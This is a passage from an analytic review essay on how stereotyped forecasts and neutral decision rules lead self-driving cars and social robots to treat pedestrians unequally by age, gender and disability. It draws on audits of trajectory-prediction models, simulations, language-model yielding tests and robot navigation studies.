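The theorem covers policies that are optimal in a given diagram, but a real planner optimises against its own forecasts, which may not match that diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that an agent's incentives often depend as much on its beliefs as on reality. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses its diagrams to describe the structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which may not be the true one.

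In a version of the example without Carol, everyone in both groups steps out 8 percent of the time. The true diagram has no arrow from group to stepping out, and the best policy, which is to go before everyone, is fair. The robot's model does have such an arrow, with chances of 0.06 and 0.14, so every policy that is optimal according to the model responds to the group. Such a policy treats the groups differently in practice only if the robot sees a label or a proxy that the group affects in the real world.

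When the model is true and the group has a response incentive, every fair policy scores worse than the best unfair one, by the theorem. But when the difference exists only in the model, the unfairness brings no benefit. Correcting the forecast for Ben would end the unequal treatment and cut the expected cost of meeting him from 1 to 0.8.

A wrong model can also miss a real difference. Suppose one group steps out 15 percent of the time and the other 8 percent, but the model predicts 8 percent for everyone. The robot will then go first every time, treating the groups identically but hitting members of the first group almost twice as often.

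### Is the rule really neutral?

One could object that an objective that adds up costs, regardless of who bears them, already reflects a position on fairness. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) argue that many definitions of fairness accept the decision-maker's objective as given. Under these definitions, an employer who predicted productivity perfectly and hired purely for profit would be fair, whatever had caused the differences in productivity. Kasy and Abebe think we should also ask who gets to choose the objective. According to *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022), such value choices are often hidden in a system's technical details, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) likewise finds that designers often make them implicitly.

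*Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A city can pay for one person to move to a neighborhood with better transport. Moving would raise a majority resident's income over the next ten years by $150,000, but a minority resident's by only $100,000, because society discriminates against the minority. A planner that maximises total income would pay for the majority resident to move, even if it counts every dollar equally and its model is perfectly accurate.

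The doorway example has a version of this problem too. The robot's objective scores collisions instead of injuries, so every collision carries the same 10-point penalty, even though a collision that bruises one person may break another's hip. If the penalty for hitting a frail person were 30 points, the robot would wait for them at any forecast above about 0.033.

This objection seems correct, but it counts against calling the rule fair, and "neutral" here does not mean fair. The label is useful because it separates faults in the forecasts from faults in the objective, which need different remedies. If someone corrects the forecasts and the gap between groups remains, the next step is to check the objective.

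It may be impossible to tell from the robot's behavior whether it uses stereotyped forecasts or values people's safety unequally. Kasy and Abebe work backwards from a set of decisions to the weights on different people's welfare that would justify it. We can do something similar at the doorway. Going before Carol, whose true chance is 0.15, makes sense only if the penalty for a collision with her is less than 1/0.15, or about 6.7 points. Waiting for Ben, whose true chance is 0.08, makes sense only if the penalty for a collision with him is more than 1/0.08, or 12.5 points. So a neutral planner with stereotyped forecasts acts like a planner with accurate forecasts that values Ben's safety almost twice as highly as Carol's.

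### Systems without a separate forecast

Some systems go directly from camera images to steering commands, with no separate forecast to inspect, so an argument about forecasts might seem not to apply to them.

The theorem still applies because it concerns the relation between observations and decisions. Carey and colleagues stress that it doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, only on the agent being good enough at getting a high score.

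An agent's behavior may also contain a hidden forecast. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions the view that even a policy for choosing actions implicitly contains a model of the world, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of it in *General agents contain world models*. They consider agents that can achieve many goals, each a sequence of subgoals. To estimate the probability of an event, they let the agent choose between the goal that the event happens at most k times in n attempts and the goal that it happens more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing, and the value of k at which it switches goals gives a rough estimate of the event's probability.

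If P is the true probability, the error in this estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is now the number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence and δ (delta) is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked well on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them.

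This only partly answers the objection. With P = 0.08, n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the error could be as large as 0.056, nearly as large as the gap between Ben's true chance and his forecast. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that cares only about the next step need not contain such a model, and they don't claim that agents that do contain one use it to plan.

Their main result assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world, so it recovers the true probabilities and would not reveal a stereotype, which is a mistake about the world. But they add that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, mistakes included, if the agent is nearly optimal according to that model. An auditor would need this second version. Without it, a tester can still change a pedestrian's apparent group and see whether the car brakes differently, but will find it hard to tell whether a forecast or an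 objective is responsible.

### When the forecasts are accurate

Anna's and Ben's numbers don't prove that their forecasts were stereotyped. Suppose that half of Ben's group have a true chance of 0.08 of stepping out and half have 0.20, while half of Anna's group have 0.08 and half have 0.04. If the robot can't tell the halves apart, the best forecasts it can make are 0.14 for everyone in Ben's group and 0.06 for everyone in Anna's. It will still go before Anna and wait for Ben, even if both have a true chance of 0.08.

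Unequal treatment isn't good evidence of a stereotype by itself. Kasy and Abebe list three reasons a rule that accepts everyone above a cut-off can fail a common test of fairness, which requires the people accepted from each group to turn out equally well on average. The decision-maker may not really be pursuing the stated objective, or bad measurements may have biased the forecasts. The forecasts may also simply be imperfect, and work on stereotypes can't remove all their errors.

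*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the trade-off that remains, using a Pareto frontier, which is the set of decision rules that can't become fairer without achieving less of the decision-maker's goal, or achieve more of that goal without becoming less fair. A planner with the best available forecasts is already at the highest-performance end of this frontier, so it can treat people more equally only by achieving less of its goal. A planner with stereotyped forecasts may be able to improve both fairness and performance, as the robot did when everyone's true chance was 0.08. But this is not guaranteed, since the employers in Bohren and colleagues' experiment seem to have penalised women more after learning the true averages.

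With the mixed groups, the robot can't make this improvement. If it went before Ben, it would also have to go before everyone it can't distinguish from him, which would raise its average penalty from 1 to 1.4.

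## Do pedestrian forecasts fail some groups, and does that change how a car drives?

The doorway examples used invented forecasts. Real forecast models predict where pedestrians will walk, and researchers can compare the predictions with where they went. Most of this research concerns self-driving cars, but researchers usually measure the error in the forecast without checking whether it would have made a car brake differently.

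### A forecast made of group averages

Some forecast models use group membership on purpose. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Forecasting Interactive Dynamics of Pedestrians with Fictitious Play*, built a model that predicts the paths of several pedestrians from a single image. A still image doesn't show how fast anyone is moving, so the model estimates each person's speed from their appearance. A neural network first estimates the probability that the person is old or young, and male or female. The model then calculates

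speed = sum over all groups a of w(a) × v(a)

Here v(a) is the average speed of group a in recorded video, and w(a) is a weight that comes from the network's probabilities. In the videos, young people moved 1.98 grid squares per frame on average and old people 1.25. Men averaged 1.78 and women 1.53.

Suppose the network is 80 percent sure that a pedestrian is old and 90 percent sure that she is a woman. The speed estimate based on age is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 1.98 = 1.40, and the estimate based on gender is 0.9 × 1.53 + 0.1 × 1.78 = 1.56. If age and gender count equally, the model predicts the average, 1.48.

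In Aigner and Cain's terms, γ is zero, because the forecast depends entirely on the groups the woman seems to belong to. Zero could be the right weight if the image contained no other information about her speed. Ma and colleagues tried to train a network to predict speed directly from appearance, but it learned nothing useful.

The formula has a different problem. If age and gender again count equally and the network classifies both with certainty, the formula predicts 1.39 for an old woman and 1.52 for an old man. Both figures are well above 1.25, the true average for old people, because the averages for men and women come mostly from younger pedestrians. So a model that sorts people by age predicts that old people will clear the road sooner than they do. The sorting is also unreliable, since the network classified age correctly 82 percent of the time and gender 78 percent.

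Ma and colleagues report the separate effect of the speed estimates for only one set of street videos, because the others did not show pedestrians clearly enough or at all. They compared the model with a version that gave everyone the same speed, using negative log loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the path a person took. When the model was given each person's destination, the speed estimates reduced the loss from 12.58 to 10.89, or about 13 percent. When it had to infer the destination, as a car would, the loss fell from 27.57 to 27.21, or about 1 percent.

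The researchers chose the 16 sequences in this comparison because the people in them were avoiding one another. The comparison suggests that group averages are somewhat better than nothing, but the researchers did not report results by group or connect the forecasts to a planner. A car's alternative to group averages is also usually better than nothing, because its camera records video.

### Watching people instead of classifying them

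Most later models use each person's past movement. The simplest method assumes that people will keep their current speed and direction. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, found that this constant-velocity model is a good approximation in most cases, although it misses some common pedestrian behavior.

More complex models add information about the surroundings. The model in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* uses the pedestrian's last 1.6 seconds of movement, the time until they would collide with a vehicle if neither changed course, and whether they are in a crossing zone. It does not use age or gender, even though the paper mentions evidence that age and fear of falling affect how people behave at crossings.

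This approach should help the older woman who walks at 1.4 meters per second, because the model can use her own pace. But it doesn't guarantee equally good forecasts for everyone. Many models track a pedestrian as a bounding box, a rectangle around the person in the camera image, and a child's box may be shaped differently from an adult's. A model trained mostly on adults may also make wrong forecasts from the way children move.

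### Errors for children and older people

Xu and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems*, tested two well-known forecast models, BiTraP and SGNet, for differences by age and gender. Both models estimate where a pedestrian is heading and use this to predict the path. Each model used 0.5 seconds of observation to predict the position of the pedestrian's bounding box over the next 1.5 seconds. The error was the squared distance, in pixels, between the box's predicted and actual coordinates.

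The recordings came from cameras on cars. The JAAD dataset was recorded mostly in Kremenchuk, Ukraine, PIE in Toronto, and TITAN in Tokyo. Xu and Wang counted people under 15 as children and people 65 or over as elderly.

BiTraP-D, the version of BiTraP that predicts a single path, had a higher mean error for children than for adults on all three datasets, by about 23 percent on JAAD, 217 percent on PIE and 25 percent on TITAN. On PIE, SGNet's error was about 254 percent higher for children and 42 percent higher for older people. Both models performed about equally well for men and women.

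Squaring the errors makes these gaps look larger than they are. A 217 percent increase in squared error means a typical miss is about 80 percent longer, and a 25 percent increase means it is about 12 percent longer.

All the tested versions of the models did significantly worse for older people than for other adults on PIE and TITAN, but better on JAAD. Only about a quarter of the pedestrians in JAAD have age labels, mostly those close to the camera, so Xu and Wang suspected that the unlabelled people had distorted the training. They retrained the models using only labelled pedestrians, but the advantage for older people remained. They attribute it mainly to chance and peculiarities of the sample.

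An earlier conference paper, *Discovering and Understanding Algorithmic Biases in Autonomous Pedestrian Trajectory Predictions* (2022), reports the same pattern for two models on three datasets. Its abstract is so similar to the 2025 report's that the two should probably count as one audit rather than independent confirmation.

### How much of the gap is real?

The most dramatic figures depend on very few children. Children make up 0.9 percent of the 1,835 pedestrians in PIE, or about 17 people, and only some of them can have been in the test data. In TITAN, they make up 1.4 percent of 8,588 pedestrians, or about 120. Many comparisons between children and adults on these datasets were not statistically significant.

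A few bad forecasts could also dominate the averages. Most of BiTraP-D's squared errors on PIE were below 3,000, but some were close to 100,000. With so few children, one or two errors of that size could account for much of the gap. The result for older people is more robust, and for BiTraP-D the probability of seeing such a difference by chance was reportedly below one in a quadrillion. That probability is surely too low, because Xu and Wang's test assumes independent observations, but they cut the recordings into two-second tracks that overlap by half, so one person can supply many similar tracks.

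Distance from the camera is a more basic problem. A half-meter forecast error covers about twice as many pixels when the pedestrian is 10 meters away as when they are 20 meters away, and the squared error is four times as large. Xu and Wang do not correct for this, but they suggest that annotators may label someone as an adult by default when the person is too far away to judge. If so, the people labelled as adults would be farther away on average and would have smaller pixel errors, even if the forecasts were equally accurate in meters for everyone.

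A small difference in distance could produce the smaller gaps, since children would need to be only about 11 percent closer to the camera than adults for their squared error to be 25 percent higher. To explain the 217 percent gap on PIE, they would need to be about 44 percent closer, which seems less likely, but PIE has only about 17 children. The audit gives a reason to suspect that forecasts are worse for children, but its estimate of how much worse is much less reliable.

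Xu and Wang also tested BiTraP-NP, a version that produces 20 possible paths, and scored only the most accurate one. On JAAD, this version had its highest error for adults. Xu and Wang acknowledge that scoring only the best path makes a model look more accurate, and other research suggests the effect can be large. Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, ran SGNet and three other models on sensor recordings from a self-driving car in Tartu, Estonia. SGNet's average error was 1.85 meters when it produced one path and 1.30 meters when the researchers scored only the best of ten. With one path each, none of the four models had a lower error than the constant-velocity model's 1.61 meters.

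Xu and Wang say they are testing statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, but they measure whether errors are equal across groups. They use squared error, which ignores direction, as displacement error does, so we can't tell from their results whether a car would expect children to enter the road too early or too late.

The audit's averages also don't show how many serious misses each group had, and the two measures can change by very different amounts. In the 2026 study of intersections, a training method that penalised large errors more heavily reduced one model's average error by about 10 percent, from 0.210 to 0.190 meters, but reduced the number of cases with an average error above one meter by 35 percent.

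Xu and Wang describe several possible remedies, including artificial training data for rare groups, and they plan to test driving in simulation. They report no results for the remedies or the simulation tests.

### The woman who moves her wheelchair backward

Xu and Wang mention disability as a concern but give results only for age and gender. In a well-known example, Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, describes testing automated-vehicle systems with a recording of a friend who propels her wheelchair backward through an intersection. The systems would have driven on and hit her. When Treviranus retested them after developers had trained them on more data about wheelchair users, they produced the same decision with greater confidence.

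This could be an example of a forecast with too little spread. Most wheelchair users move in the direction they are facing, so more data about them could make a model more certain that a woman facing away from the road is leaving it when she is entering it. But this is an anecdote about one person, with no published error rates. It is also unclear from the story whether the systems predicted the wrong direction or failed to recognise her as a pedestrian.

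Even a perfect forecast model can't predict the movements of someone the car hasn't detected, so faults in detection are a separate problem from faults in forecasting. An early audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found that detectors were clearly worse at detecting children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight newer detectors and found that the proportion of children they missed was 20.14 percent higher than the proportion of adults. The overall gaps were much smaller for gender (1.19 percent) and skin tone (0.44 percent), although the detectors missed women more often than men at night. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, found that detectors are worse at noticing people from the side, which is usually how a car sees someone crossing in front of it.

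Poor detection can still make forecasts worse. In the Tartu recordings, some pedestrians first appeared in the system's data when they were already very close to the car, so the system had little past movement to work from. When Zabolotnii and colleagues cut SGNet's input from eight past positions to two, its error rose from 1.39 to 2.19 meters, even when they counted only the best of five predicted paths. If a car detects children later than adults, it will probably also forecast their paths less accurately, and it should then give more weight to an age label because it has less evidence about the individual.

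### Does a worse forecast change the driving?

Distelzweig and colleagues found that even perfect forecasts did not improve the planners they tested. Results from other experiments are more complicated, so the gaps between groups may still matter.

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected eight forecast models to a simulated car and drove it among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles that could react to it. They used two planners and ran 50 scenarios for each model in each experiment. The driving score averaged safety, speed and comfort, where safety depended on how often the car came within a meter of someone.

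Each model's error on a fixed set of recordings, which is the usual measure, had no significant relationship with the driving score. But the errors that the same models made while the car was driving were strongly related to the score for both planners.

The two measurements differ because a forecast can change what happens next. In a recording, the pedestrian reacted to how the car drove at the time. If a new forecast model makes the car brake earlier, the pedestrian may step out instead of waiting, and the model then has to predict behavior that isn't in the recording. Tran and colleagues call this the dynamics gap and estimate that it explains 77 percent of the discrepancy between recorded error and driving score for one planner and 70 percent for the other.

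Computing time also affected how well the car drove. The constant-velocity model takes about a thousandth of a second per forecast, while LaneGCN, a neural network that uses maps and the movements of other road users, takes 24 times as long. When the more sophisticated planner had to work in real time, the car scored 0.753 with the constant-velocity model and 0.637 with LaneGCN. When the researchers slowed the simulation to give the planner 30 times as long, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742.

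These results make it hard to draw conclusions about driving from Xu and Wang's audit, which measured errors on recordings, but they don't show that the gaps are harmless. Tran and colleagues compared forecast models that vary in speed as well as accuracy. When a single model makes worse forecasts for children than for adults, its computing time is the same for both, so speed can't hide the effect of the errors. The connection between error and driving might therefore be closer across groups than across models. Tran and colleagues don't break down their results by group, so their results don't show whether it is.

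Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, also found that more accurate forecasts did not always lead to better driving. In some cases, the car drove at least as well with a forecasting model that had up to 86 percent fewer parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) than the full version. They concluded that the consistency of forecasts from one moment to the next also matters. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak relationship between consistency and driving, but the two studies used different planners and simulators, which may explain the disagreement. Bouzidi and colleagues' experiment was only partly a closed-loop test, because the other road users' movements were replayed from recordings and could not change in response to the car.

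Their two planners show why the same forecast error could harm a group in one car but not in another. One planner uses only the most probable path for each person. If a forecast model exaggerated the uncertainty about wheelchair users but got their most probable path right, this planner would treat them like anyone else, whereas the robot in the clearance example would stop. The other planner prepares for several possible paths, so a forecast that exaggerated how often children dart into the road could change its plan even if that path was still rated unlikely.

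### One simulation with results by age

*VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) reports a rare closed-loop test with separate results for different groups. It tests a system of two AI models in CARLA, a driving simulator. When the car comes within 15 meters of a pedestrian at an intersection, the first model describes the camera image. The second uses this description and the recent movements of the car and pedestrian to predict whether the pedestrian will yield to the car and to classify them as a child, an adult or a senior. If it predicts that the pedestrian won't yield, the car brakes harder as it gets closer.

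In one version, the car used the same braking distances for everyone, as a neutral decision rule would. The researchers ran 60 scenarios for each age group, 40 of them with a pedestrian who did not yield. They counted a conflict whenever the car and pedestrian came within two seconds of colliding at their current speeds.

| Age group | Crossings wrongly forecast as yielding (out of 40) | Conflicts with the same distances for everyone (out of 60) | Conflicts with distances adjusted for age (out of 60) |
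|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 18 to 65 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Over 65 | 3 | 11 | 5 |

With equal distances, children and seniors had at least five times as many conflicts as adults. The counts are small, but if children and adults were at equal risk, a difference as large as 10 to 2 would occur only about 3 percent of the time.

Wrong forecasts of whether a pedestrian would yield can explain only a minority of these conflicts. The system made three wrong forecasts for children, so it had judged the child's intention correctly in at least seven of the 10 conflicts with children. The same is true of at least eight of the 11 conflicts with seniors. Some other difference, such as how long people stayed in front of the car, must have contributed, but the published results don't identify it.

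Pu and colleagues simulated pedestrians with CARLA's standard walking behavior, without adapting it to how real children or older people behave. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), pedestrians with this standard behavior collided with vehicles in 23.3 percent of crossings, compared with 7.5 percent for a model based more closely on human behavior. Even the lower rate is above that of real traffic. The simulation is therefore better evidence that equal braking rules can have unequal results than of how unequal those results would be on a real street.

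Pu and colleagues also tested the system on 24 clips of real traffic from the PIE dataset. It judged intentions correctly for all eight adults, seven of eight seniors and six of eight children. The pattern is similar, but it depends on only three mistakes, and the system was not driving the car.

In another version of the simulation, the car used larger distances for children and seniors. The distance that triggered emergency control rose from 9.35 meters to 13.1 for children and 11.2 for seniors. The larger distances more than halved conflicts for both groups. The planner now treated people differently by age, so it was no longer neutral, but the outcomes became more equal.

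The experiment doesn't show that the car needed to know anyone's age. The researchers tried different distances for children and seniors but did not test longer ones for adults. Using the children's distances for everyone might protect all three groups at least as well and would avoid the harm of mistaking a child for an adult. It would presumably slow the car, and a fair comparison would have to measure that delay.

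None of these driving studies changes only one group's forecasts and measures how the car's behavior changes. That experiment would most directly test whether stereotyped forecasts lead to unequal driving, but there seems to be no published example of it.

### When a language model decides whether to stop

Some experimental driving systems use language models to help make decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether details about a pedestrian affect such models' decisions to stop. They started with 3,157 written descriptions of real traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They then added one or two details about the pedestrian, such as gender or disability, and asked each model whether the car should stop.

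Qwen-3, a small model, returned a decision to stop 92 percent of the time when the description didn't mention gender, but only 61 percent of the time when the pedestrian was described as female. When the pedestrian was described as paralysed, the rate fell to 10 percent. Other models showed much smaller differences. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95 percent of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6 percent of people with any other disability status. Most of the differences for GPT-4o, a larger but older model, were not statistically significant.

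One possible explanation is that the models predict that a paralysed person will stay put. If so, they give too much weight to the group and too little to the description, in which the person is trying to cross. But Yoldas and colleagues recorded only the decision to stop, so a model might instead have forecast correctly but given less weight to that person's safety.

Their test of models that interpret images comes closer to separating these explanations. Each model first judged whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car needed to stop for them to cross safely. The researchers kept only the images for which it answered yes to both. They then asked it separately whether the car should stop and what it thought the pedestrian's gender, skin tone and other characteristics were.

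Differences between groups remained even among people the models had predicted would cross, so a simple error about their intentions can't explain them. Of these people, Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35 percent of those it identified as women and 28 percent of those it identified as men. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7 percent of those it placed in the lightest skin category and none in the darkest. But the photographs also differed in other ways, and Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that this test is less reliable than the one with written descriptions.

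The low rates are strange in themselves. LLaVA-NeXT, another of the models, typically gave stopping as the action in only about 1 percent of the cases where its earlier answer was that stopping was necessary. If a car used this model to make decisions, correcting the forecasts for one group would probably do very little to protect that group.

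## Do robots that move among people treat groups differently?

A car that has detected a pedestrian mostly decides whether to slow down or stop. A robot in a shopping mall or hospital has more choices, such as how much room to leave when it passes someone and whom to serve first. These choices often depend on guesses about what people will do or like. Researchers have described many ways these guesses could make a robot treat groups differently, but have measured few actual differences.

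### How robots learn manners

A robot that stops for one group and speeds past another treats them differently even if it never touches anyone. *Look Further* (2026), which presents a navigation system for residential buildings, describes a web survey in which people watched clips of robots passing a bystander. They rated stopping as the most polite and most trustworthy behavior and passing quickly as the least. There is also no single correct distance for a robot to keep, since the distance people prefer may vary with the situation, their culture and their personality, according to *Walking with Robots* (2026).

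Many robots learn how to move around people from demonstrations, usually recordings of people walking among one another. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for the penalties that would make the recorded paths the best ones available, and the robot then plans with those penalties. Suppose people in the recordings leave 1.2 meters when they pass a man in a hooded top and 0.8 meters when they pass anyone else. If the algorithm has data on clothing, it may fit this difference by adding a penalty for being near a hooded top. The people may have kept their distance because they wrongly expected trouble, but their mistake is now part of the robot's penalties. The robot's decision rule is then no longer neutral, and better forecasts won't remove the difference.

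Robots also use forecasts of people's paths, and these forecasts can go wrong in the same ways as a car's. In *From Learning to Relearning*, Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) give the example of a robot trained on data that includes nobody with a mobility impairment. The robot may wrongly predict where people who walk slowly are going and get in their way.

A robot can also infer a trait and use it to decide how much room to give someone. Hurtado and colleagues analyse a 2019 model by Patompak and colleagues that draws a separate comfort zone around each person. Its inputs are the person's gender, their distance from the robot and how well they know it. Fixed rules turn these inputs into a near or far boundary that the robot's path should not cross. The robot then learns from people's emotional reactions, but this adjusts only the familiarity part of the model. Hurtado and colleagues read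 the rules as never giving women the near boundary. A woman who is happy for the robot to come closer therefore cannot teach it to do so.

This is a forecast of what someone wants, and the part based on gender doesn't change in response to her own reactions, however often she meets the robot. Hurtado and colleagues accept that women may prefer more room around other people, but argue that this needn't apply to robots. They also point out that a guide robot that stays too far from women could lose them on the way. They base their argument on reading the model's rules, and did not measure how much farther the robot stays from women in practice or whether women mind.

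Testing can miss this kind of problem when it leaves out a group. Hurtado and colleagues cite a 2020 assistive robot study that excluded women from its corridor trials because of research on gender differences in spatial problem solving. Trials without women can't show whether the robot works worse for them.

### A robot built to stereotype

Wagner (2015), in *Robots that Stereotype*, deliberately built a robot that stereotypes people, which most designers would rather avoid. Wagner did this because a robot on a rescue team has little time to get to know each new person it works with.

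His robot keeps a model of each person it has worked with, which lists their appearance, the actions they took and the rewards that followed. The algorithm calculates the distance between two people by dividing the number of actions and rewards that appear in only one of their models by the number that appear in either. If each model has five such entries and they share four, two of the six distinct entries are unshared, so the distance is 2/6, or about 0.33.

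The algorithm starts with each person in a separate cluster and keeps merging the closest clusters until none are closer than a set threshold. The merged models, called stereotypes, average their members' rewards and keep any action that at least half of the members took. The robot then trains a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of tests, to pick a stereotype from a person's appearance. When someone new arrives, the robot picks a stereotype for them and uses it to predict what they will do.

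The merging rule removes much of the variety within a group. If six of ten firefighters carry an axe, the stereotype is that firefighters carry axes.

Wagner tested the algorithm on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. In the test game, the robot and a person each chose one of three tools. Both scored 10 points if their tools belonged to the same occupation, such as an axe and a fire extinguisher, and nothing otherwise. The scoring was the same for everyone, so the robot's choice depended on which tool it predicted the person would take. One actor played all the firefighters, police officers and emergency medical technicians, using Halloween costumes, wigs and false beards.

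Stereotypes helped the robot learn faster. In an earlier simulation, it needed an average of 10.2 interactions to build an 80 percent accurate model of a new partner, but only 4.45 when it could start from a stereotype. In the game with the actor, a robot that had met one person from each occupation and looked only at the most informative feature chose the right tool 45 percent of the time. After meeting three from each, it could choose correctly every time from the color of the uniform alone. But stereotypes were bound to look useful in this game, because it was designed so that the uniform always matched the occupation and people nearly always chose the tools of their trade.

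Wagner also made the simulated robot misread half of its partners' actions, and its performance suffered mainly while the misreadings lasted. Unusual partners could lower its performance for longer. In one simulation, the robot played 15 rounds with each of 15 people dressed as firefighters, two of whom always chose other tools. When these two were its second and third partners, its success rate fell from 98 percent to 28 percent with the fourth partner and was still only 64 percent with the fifteenth. When they were its twelfth and thirteenth partners, its success rate recovered to 76 percent almost at once. On average, the robot chose correctly in 125 of the 225 rounds if it met the unusual partners early, and in 187 if it met them late.

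The unusual partners got poor help themselves. When the physical robot met its first one, it chose the wrong tool in all four rounds.

In another set of experiments, every firefighter the robot had met happened to have a beard, so it treated beards as the best sign of a firefighter. Wagner says that meeting a wider variety of people removes such accidental associations, which seems right, but it wouldn't remove real ones. The robot could also ask about gender, age and skin color, which Wagner had assigned at random. In a town where most firefighters are men, more experience would confirm the link with gender, and a robot that couldn't see a woman's uniform might fail to treat her as a firefighter.

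Wagner thinks it would clearly be wrong to use race to decide whom to rescue, but he sees no alternative to categories for a robot that has to deal with many people. He may be right that such a robot needs categories, since even Aigner and Cain's best forecast uses the group average. The practical question is how quickly evidence about the individual outweighs that average. Wagner's experiments are unusual in measuring both forecasts and the actions that followed, but he compared occupational groups and did not test whether the robot served men and women, or old and young people, equally well.

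### Predicting who will get in the way

Some people block robots for fun. Park, Ondřej and colleagues, in *HI Robot*, trained a forecast model to recognise them early, so that a robot entertaining guests in a public place could steer around them. The training data came from 2.5 hours of recordings of a robot in an office kitchen. The model estimates the probability, c, that a person intends to block the robot, using only the person's speed and their position and direction relative to the robot.

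The planner turns this probability into room. It multiplies the probability of each path the robot might take by a factor that shrinks as the path gets closer to a person. With the constants that Park and colleagues plot, the factor is

factor = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01 × e^((120 + 80c − d)/10))

where d is the distance in centimeters. The factor falls to one half at a distance of about 74 + 80c, which is 74 centimeters for someone who is certain not to block the robot and 154 for someone who is certain to. The formula is the same for everybody. But if the forecasts for one group were too high by 0.25, its members would get about 20 centimeters more room than other people who behaved the same way.

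Being given more room isn't always a disadvantage. In simulations with a dense recorded crowd, planners that assumed the same c for everyone took routes 11 to 64 percent longer than the robot's. The robot saved some of this distance by cutting in front of people it predicted were unlikely to block it. The favorable forecast put these people at a disadvantage, as it did Anna at the doorway.

The model wrongly flagged 569 (about 7 percent) of the 7,789 positions in which nobody was blocking the robot. Most of these errors involved people who passed close to the robot or stood near it or on its path. The model might therefore mistake someone who uses a walking frame and can't step aside quickly for a blocker, but Park and colleagues do not report errors by age, gender or disability.

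They suggest that adding height, age or gender could make the model more accurate. They also describe an earlier system, by Brščić and colleagues, which assumes that only unaccompanied children abuse robots. It estimates the risk of abuse from how long someone has been interacting with the robot and how many children are present. Age may well help predict abuse, but a child who stands quietly beside some friends would be rated a higher risk because the friends are there. A gain in average accuracy wouldn't show how often this happens.

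### Learning and relearning

Hurtado and colleagues propose that robots check their own behavior for bias after they start work. In the first stage of their framework, learning, the robot imitates how people move while obeying added rules, such as keeping to the right. In the second stage, relearning, it checks whether it treats groups differently and changes the reward it was trained on.

The robot logs data such as its speed, its distance from people and its forecast errors. An algorithm sorts these records into clusters of similar encounters, then calculates how strongly each cluster is associated with a protected attribute such as gender. If the association is above a chosen threshold and there is no good reason for it, the robot loses reward for the behavior and trains again.

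Suppose a cleaning robot has logged 1,000 passes, half of them around women, and that it left an unusually wide gap in 300. If 240 of the wide passes were around women, they account for 80 percent of the wide passes but only half of all passes. Suppose also that the robot's training gives a wide pass around a woman 10 points and a normal one 9. A penalty of 2 points would cut the score for the wide pass to 8, and the robot would start passing women at the normal distance. (These numbers are invented, and Hurtado and colleagues leave the threshold and the size of the penalty open.)

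They apply the idea to three imagined robots. The first cleans the floors of a shopping mall and uses the comfort zones described above. Gender is an explicit input to that model, so the simplest remedy is to remove it and retrain the robot. The second guides visitors around the mall and may have learned from biased demonstrations whom to help first when several people ask at once. The third delivers medicine in a hospital. It might learn from old records that men tolerate more pain, and so bring them their medicine later, or that women wait longer in emergency rooms, and so keep them waiting. Relearning would find the clusters of late deliveries and penalise them, which should lead the robot to rely on medical urgency instead.

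None of these robots exists. Other researchers had developed the methods for imitation and clustering, but Hurtado and colleagues report no experiment that combines them, either on a robot or in simulation. They therefore support their claim that the framework can "effectively diminish bias" only with argument.

The argument also has some gaps. Relearning changes the reward, so if the fault is a stereotyped forecast, the robot may keep the forecast and learn to override it. The penalty adds a group term to the objective, and if someone later corrected the forecast, that term could push the robot too far the other way. The method also needs to know which group people belong to. Hurtado and colleagues admit that this information is rarely available, and suggest that clusters found without it could at least trigger an alarm for further analysis.

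Someone would then have to decide whether the difference was justified, because a clustering algorithm can't do that by itself. Hurtado and colleagues consider it acceptable for a robot to move at a different speed around older people, but not around people of a different race.

### Unequal service without forecasts of behavior

A robot can serve groups unequally without predicting what anyone will do or want. In *Fair navigation planning*, Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) simulated a drone that searches Oxford for disaster victims. The drone leaves from a fire station in the city center and must return before its battery runs out. It uses census data to find as many people as possible, and counts each person equally.

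The center is densely populated, so a simple plan is to search thoroughly around the station. But many of the people who live there are students. More than half of the people found this way are between 20 and 24, compared with about 15 percent of the city's population. If exactly half are in that age group, someone in it is about 5.7 times as likely to be found as someone outside it, or (0.50/0.15) ÷ (0.50/0.85).

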